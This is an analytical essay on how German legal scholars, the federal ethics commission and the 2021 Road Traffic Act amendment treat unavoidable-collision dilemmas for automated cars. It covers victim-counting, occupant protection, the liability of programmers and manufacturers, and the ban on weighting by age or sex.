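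Schuster proposes another defence for the programmer, which would extend the doctrine of conflict of duties beyond duties to act. Under that doctrine, someone who can save only one of two drowning people may choose either, since the law does not demand the impossible. Schuster argues that giving the car a rule is an act, whatever the rule, even one to brake without steering. On this view, the programmer has several duties not to kill and cannot fulfil them all.

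Some authors deny that prohibitions can conflict, while others think they can. Schuster takes an example from the deadly crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a music festival in Duisburg. A person whom the crowd pushes forward may have to step on one of two people who have fallen. Schuster thinks it would be wrong to treat this as an unlawful attack.

He also sees that the comparison fails because the person in the crowd has no way out, while the programmer could refuse to work on such software. Schuster replies that refusing would gain nothing, since about three thousand people would still die on German roads every year, and other countries might develop the technology instead. He neither adopts nor rejects the idea, but Beck finds it plausible.

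Hilgendorf doubts that the defence of conflict of duties can be transferred from human beings to machines, but this does not answer Schuster, who applies it to the programmer. A better reply follows from Hilgendorf's own premises. If conflict of duties *justified* the killing, the victim would have to tolerate it, which is the result Hilgendorf most wants to avoid. Schuster notices this problem in his crowd example and considers saying that the act does not meet the definition of an offence. That would acquit the programmer without necessarily requiring the victim to tolerate the act.

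### The people inside the car

Manufacturers also have to decide how far a car should protect its own passengers. Hilgendorf holds that passengers, like everyone else, have no duty to sacrifice their lives.

In the first example, a car that can neither brake in time nor swerve safely is heading for a group of people lying on the road. It could save them by driving into a concrete pillar, which would kill its occupants. Neither law nor ethics requires this, even if the people on the road outnumber those in the car, because the occupants did not share the danger. In the second example, the car is heading for a stranded lorry loaded with explosives. A collision would kill the three people in the lorry and the driver of the car. Everyone is in the same danger, so the car must try to swerve, even if this puts its driver's life at serious risk.

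The lorry case is easy because the car's driver will die in the explosion if the car drives on, so swerving can only improve the driver's chances. Even a car built solely to protect its driver would swerve. The case would be difficult if everyone were in equal danger and the car could save either its driver or the three others. Hilgendorf's rule of the lesser evil would then apparently require the car to sacrifice its driver, although he also writes that manufacturers have no duty to sacrifice the occupants of their own cars.

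Another objection to the pillar example is that the passengers are safe only if their car kills someone else, and they chose to travel in it. Beck argues that bystanders should bear less risk than users, which would favour the people on the road. Hilgendorf could answer that passengers who accept the ordinary risks of a journey have not agreed to die for strangers.

He also argues on practical grounds that manufacturers could not reasonably be expected to install what he calls a self-destruct mechanism, nor buyers to use a car that has one. Schuster mentions the companies' interest in sales and says that nobody would buy a car that would sacrifice its occupants rather than others. Beck says that a manufacturer or seller may get into legal difficulty by failing to tell customers that its cars give their occupants no special protection. Hilgendorf expects cases like his two examples to occur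 only in theory, and hopes his rules will encourage manufacturers to keep improving belts, airbags and bodywork.

### An inspection for algorithms

Hilgendorf proposes an "Algorithmen-TÜV", named after the organisations that inspect German cars for roadworthiness, to decide before anyone dies which risks are acceptable. A state authority under democratic supervision would run a special approval procedure that collision-avoidance systems, and perhaps all algorithms that make especially risky decisions, would have to pass before going on sale. He also considers certification. He notes that an authority that refused approval would have to answer for keeping a life-saving system off the road.

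Beck likewise suggests that the legislature could decide how cars should behave in a dilemma and make this a condition of approval. Programmers would then know which rule to write, and courts would have a standard for judging them. But approval would not protect a manufacturer that ignored later accidents, since the duty to monitor the product continues after the sale.

That duty matters most for cars that keep learning. Hilgendorf raised with Gelowicz the question of who is liable if nobody programmed a car wrongly but it taught itself bad behaviour after leaving the factory. An inspection before the sale could not find a fault that developed later. The authority would have to test how the car learns, or require the manufacturer to resubmit the software whenever its behaviour changes.

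## What the commission adopted and what became law

Hilgendorf was arguing for two of his main ideas before the ethics commission existed. He traces gradation of wrong to an essay he published in 2015. In October of that year, he proposed to a committee of the Bavarian state parliament that permitted risk should limit charges of negligence. Similar ideas appear in the report that the transport ministry (BMVI) published in June 2017. But the commission was more hesitant than Hilgendorf about setting rules for whom a car should hit, and parliament later left most of that question out of the statute.

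Rules 7 to 9 deal with collisions that a car can no longer avoid. Rule 7 gives human life the highest priority and requires programmers to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people. According to rule 8, true dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another, depend on the actual situation and on how the people in it behave, so they cannot be clearly standardised or programmed in a way that is ethically beyond doubt.

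Rule 9 prohibits any classification of people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, and any offsetting of victims against one another. However, general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be defensible". The rule also forbids those who help create mobility risks to sacrifice people who are not involved.

| Question | Hilgendorf | Commission's report, BMVI |
|---|---|---|
| Do people come before property? | Always | Yes (rule 7) |
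| May age or sex count? | No | No (rule 9) |
| Can it be lawful to kill an innocent person to save more? | No | No (section 1.6) |
| Can programmers settle life against life in advance? | Yes, by general rules | Not clearly, and not beyond ethical doubt (rule 8) |
| Must the car choose fewer victims if all are in danger? | Yes | "May be defensible", without full consensus |
| Whom may the car not sacrifice? | People who were not already in danger | People not involved in creating mobility risks |
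| Is a careful manufacturer liable? | No, as with airbags | No, as with airbags |

Rule 7 puts people before property. The commission points out that hitting an object may make a road tanker leak or cut off the electricity of a whole metropolitan region, which could injure many more people than hitting the object would save from injury. It kept the rule because it is technically feasible and prevents the most harm in most accidents, whereas no car could yet calculate such consequences.

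The commission's airbag example differs slightly from Hilgendorf's. If an airbag goes off by mistake and kills someone, the commission argues, the death is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything reasonable to keep such risks low. The example fits a faulty sensor better than a dilemma, because a car that steers towards one child instead of two is doing what its programmers intended. Rule 2 is more useful here because it sets a threshold for permitted risk. The state may approve automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers do.

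### Deciding in advance

Rule 8 is based on the difference between judging an act afterwards and writing a rule beforehand. A court looks back at one accident and considers its special circumstances. The commission doubts that anyone can readily turn such judgments into general instructions for a car. It would like a public body, such as a federal office for investigating accidents with automated vehicles, to evaluate experience systematically. Under rule 5, manufacturers should keep dilemmas from arising, for instance by limiting cars to controllable surroundings or giving them better brakes.

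The BMVI report illustrates the worry with a car on a hillside road where several children are playing. A human driver could choose between going over the cliff and running into the children. In a fully automated car, the programmer or a self-learning system would make that choice. The commission argues that even if the choice were right, it would be someone else's choice about the driver's life. If the state prescribed the program, it would be imposing its own idea of right conduct. The commission thinks this conflicts with humanism, which puts the individual at the centre.

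Hilgendorf also appeals to humanism, but he does so to support rules for dilemmas, and he regards leaving out such rules as a decision too. The commission's argument from the driver's freedom works only if the driver's own life is at stake. When three children jump in front of a car, the driver has no better claim than the programmer to decide which of them dies.

Under Rule 8, programmers' solutions to dilemmas cannot be clear and beyond doubt, but programmers are not forbidden to write them. Hilgendorf also has doubts, about D at the roadside, probabilities and helmets. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether somebody should lay down rules for dilemmas despite such doubts.

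Rule 8 also states that a driver who kills to save others acts unlawfully but "not necessarily" culpably. Hilgendorf's later view of this driver may be stricter than his earlier one. In *Tod durch Algorithmus*, the Trier law professor von Ungern-Sternberg (2019) cites his overview article *Automatisiertes Fahren und Recht* (2018) for what she takes to be the prevailing opinion. On this view, a driver who actively steers towards people who were not in danger has, in principle, no excuse, and the supra-statutory excuse is open only to someone who chooses among people in the same danger.

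In his 2017 chapter, Hilgendorf did not limit the excuse in this way. If he holds the view that von Ungern-Sternberg attributes to him, both where a car should steer and whether a human driver goes unpunished depend on shared danger. A driver who swerved into D would be guilty, while one who hit a single child instead of two could be excused. The commission's "not necessarily" is compatible with either view.

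### Two reasons for reducing the number of victims

The commission gives a reason for counting victims that Hilgendorf does not use in his chapter. The switchman can see which worker will die, but when a programmer writes a rule for all cars, nobody knows whom it will kill. The commission concludes that a program may minimise the number of victims without violating human dignity, provided that it reduces every road user's risk equally. Such a program is in the interest even of those it later kills, because it also reduced their risk before anyone could identify them as victims.

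The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, as Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin did in 2015. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be.

The condition "in equal measure" is demanding. Suppose a car must hit either one person or a group of three. If it chose by tossing a coin, each of the four would have a one-in-two chance of dying. A rule that always spares the group reduces this to one in four for people who are equally likely to be in any of the four positions. But someone who is always the person alone will certainly die under the rule. In general, if *p* is a person's probability of being in the group when such a collision happens, their risk of death under the rule is 1 − *p*, so the rule is better for them than the coin only if *p* is greater than one half.

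People who cycle to work alone and families who walk to school together do not have the same *p*, so a rule could greatly reduce total deaths without reducing everyone's risk equally. The lone cyclist might still be safer than among human drivers if automated cars had far fewer accidents overall. The commission does not specify whether programmers should compare their rule with human driving or with another program, although the result may depend on which comparison they use.

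The argument also allows more than Hilgendorf wants. Always steering towards the fewest victims lowers the average risk whether or not those victims were in danger before the car swerved, so the argument would allow the car to kill D. Directly after the vaccination comparison, the commission refuses to infer that anyone may sacrifice one person to save several. It classifies every killing or serious injury by an automated system as a wrong and rejects any duty to die for others.

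Hilgendorf's distinction between making the system and the later death explains how the commission can approve of a program and condemn what the program does without contradicting itself. The commission relies on this distinction when it discusses manufacturers, but does not use it to explain the vaccination argument.

If people's lives are already in immediate danger, the commission considers it defensible to require the car to take the path that kills the fewest people. This is very close to Hilgendorf's solution for the three children, the case he finds clearest, although he requires only that the danger be basically equal, not immediate. But the members of his commission concede that they did not bring this discussion to a satisfactory end or agree in every respect, and they recommend further research.

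### Who is uninvolved?

The last sentence of rule 9 protects people based on their role in traffic, while Hilgendorf asks whether they were already in danger. Both criteria forbid the car from swerving into a pedestrian on the pavement, because the pedestrian has not created a mobility risk and is not in the car's path.

Hilgendorf and rule 9 differ on D if he has crawled out of the same wrecked car as the three people on the road. All four had been travelling by car, so D is no less involved than the others, and rule 9 gives him no special protection. Hilgendorf protects him because the approaching car was not heading for him. The three children, by contrast, were all on foot and are presumably all uninvolved. The car kills an uninvolved child whichever way it steers, so this sentence of rule 9 does not determine which way it should steer.

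The sentence is also hard to apply to passengers. In section 1.7, the commission writes that people should not have to give up their lives for others merely because they are using a car, so self-protection does not automatically come second. It then repeats that those involved in mobility risks must not sacrifice the uninvolved. The commission does not resolve the conflict between these statements. In Hilgendorf's case of the concrete pillar, the passengers could rely on the first and the people on the road on the second.

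### How much came from Hilgendorf?

Hilgendorf led the working group on unavoidable harm, and the order of the argument in section 1.6 suggests that he influenced it. The commission classifies the killing as a wrong, denies any duty of sacrifice, distinguishes people already in danger from outsiders, and then protects the manufacturer, using airbags and seat belts as its example. Hilgendorf takes the same steps in the same order. Their agreement on the ban on offsetting lives is much weaker evidence of his influence, since nearly all German criminal lawyers accept the ban. The distinction between people in the same danger and outsiders was not new either, as the debate about the supra-statutory excuse shows.

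The commission cites Hilgendorf's chapter in a footnote to its recommendation for further research, which does not identify the source of any rule. The footnote also lists four other works, including one by Joerden, who considers it lawful for the car to stay on course. The vaccination argument probably came from Nida-Rümelin, who had spoken to the commission about dilemmas. Von Ungern-Sternberg also credits him and Hevelke with this argument.

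The published report does not attribute these passages to individual members. Hilgendorf probably shaped the paragraphs on legal wrong and on manufacturers, but the commission did not adopt the firm duty to reduce the number of victims that he had called for in his chapter.

### From the action plan to the Road Traffic Act

In an action plan that the transport ministry sent to parliament in August 2017, Germany's federal government (Bundesregierung 2017) promised to work towards a binding legal framework for programming "driving computers", including rules for unavoidable accidents. Under its three principles, programmers should avoid such situations as far as possible, put preventing injury before preventing property damage, and never classify people by personal traits. The government left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another, as well as the principles of reducing the number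 of victims and protecting uninvolved people.

The Bundesregierung's summary of the commission's results changed rule 9 slightly. In the rule, the sentence on reducing injuries is separate from the prohibitions around it. The summary turned those prohibitions into "narrow" conditions under which a program that reduces the number of injuries could be defensible. This leaves it unclear how programmers can count victims without offsetting them against one another. Gradation of wrong would offer an answer, because the car would have to choose the smaller number of victims but the killing would remain unlawful. The government instead promised to continue and deepen the study of dilemmas, with support from a public institution.

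Since July 2021, section 1e of Germany's Road Traffic Act has required vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering human lives, it may not apply any "further weighting on the basis of personal characteristics".

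This clause turns rule 7 and the first sentence of rule 9 into law, but it does not mention the number of victims. Parliament probably left open whether that number matters, and section 1e probably allows a manufacturer to follow either Hilgendorf or Joerden. The duty to reduce harm could be read to require what Hilgendorf demands for the three children, since three deaths are more harm than one. But that reading would also send the car towards D, because section 1e has no exception for people who were safe or uninvolved. Parliament is unlikely to have settled such a disputed question with a general phrase about reducing harm.

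Section 1e also does not state whether the resulting death is unlawful. Prosecutors and courts must still decide this under section 34 and the law on intent and permitted risk. The binding standard Beck had suggested now exists for personal traits, but not for the number of people at risk.

A government decree of June 2022 added a rule about passengers, in response to a Mercedes representative who had said that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants first. If a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not put its occupants' safety above that of the other people.

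This is hard to reconcile with Hilgendorf's statement that manufacturers may program cars to protect their occupants "under all circumstances", except in shared danger. His solution to the pillar case may still be permissible. He lets the car drive on because its occupants were not in danger, and he would spare a bystander in that position for the same reason.

### The constitutional case for counting

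Two years before the Act, von Ungern-Sternberg had argued that Germany needed a statute on dilemmas. She thought the criminal liability of programmers was unclear and that manufacturers had a commercial reason to favour their own customers. She believed passengers deserve no such preference, because a self-driving car relieves them of the decision, as a train or an aircraft does, and their lives are worth no more than anyone else's.

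She does not share the commission's unease about deciding in advance. The state already does so when it sets criteria for distributing donor organs or authorises the police to kill someone who is threatening another person's life. In her view, such rules violate human dignity only if they use the wrong criteria, and the number of victims is not a wrong criterion.

In von Ungern-Sternberg's example, a car is heading for four pedestrians crossing the road and can avoid them only by driving onto the pavement, where it will very probably kill one person. She argues that a law allowing this would differ from the power to shoot down a hijacked plane, because it would distribute the risks of traffic so as to protect as many people as possible rather than directly take anyone's life. It would also favour no particular class of people, since chance determines who is in the larger or smaller group,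 though this point is weaker for people who usually travel alone.

Von Ungern-Sternberg goes further than Hilgendorf and the commission, who would both protect the person on the pavement. She does not think that the constitution *requires* the car to swerve. In her view, Parliament could also choose a random generator or place the risk on people who break traffic rules, if the car can recognise them.

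Another of her options is for parliament to define areas of risk. In a dilemma, a self-driving car would have to stay in its lane, or at least on the road, much as a train stays on its rails. Pedestrians on the pavement would then know that it would not swerve towards them. The rule would also protect D at the roadside, whether he was a passer-by or had come from the wrecked car, and however far away the approaching car was when its brakes failed. It would therefore avoid the main difficulty with shared danger. But parliament would be protecting D because of where he is, whereas Hilgendorf derives his protection from the high value of the individual.

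von Ungern-Sternberg also finds a complication in the ban on personal traits, which everyone in this debate supports. Age and sex affect how likely people are to survive a crash. According to figures she quotes, if a man and a woman of similar age are driving the two cars in a collision, the woman is 28 percent more likely to die. A driver aged 70 is three times as likely to die as one aged 20. A car that ignores these differences underestimates the danger to women and older people, while a car that considers them will more often steer towards men and the young.

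She thinks programmers may use the traits to predict injuries, as long as they do not treat any life as worth less. The commission prohibits "any" classification by such traits, which seems to rule this out. The Act forbids only "weighting", which may allow prediction. Hilgendorf has the same problem, because he wants cars to ignore age and sex but to consider how likely each person is to be hurt.
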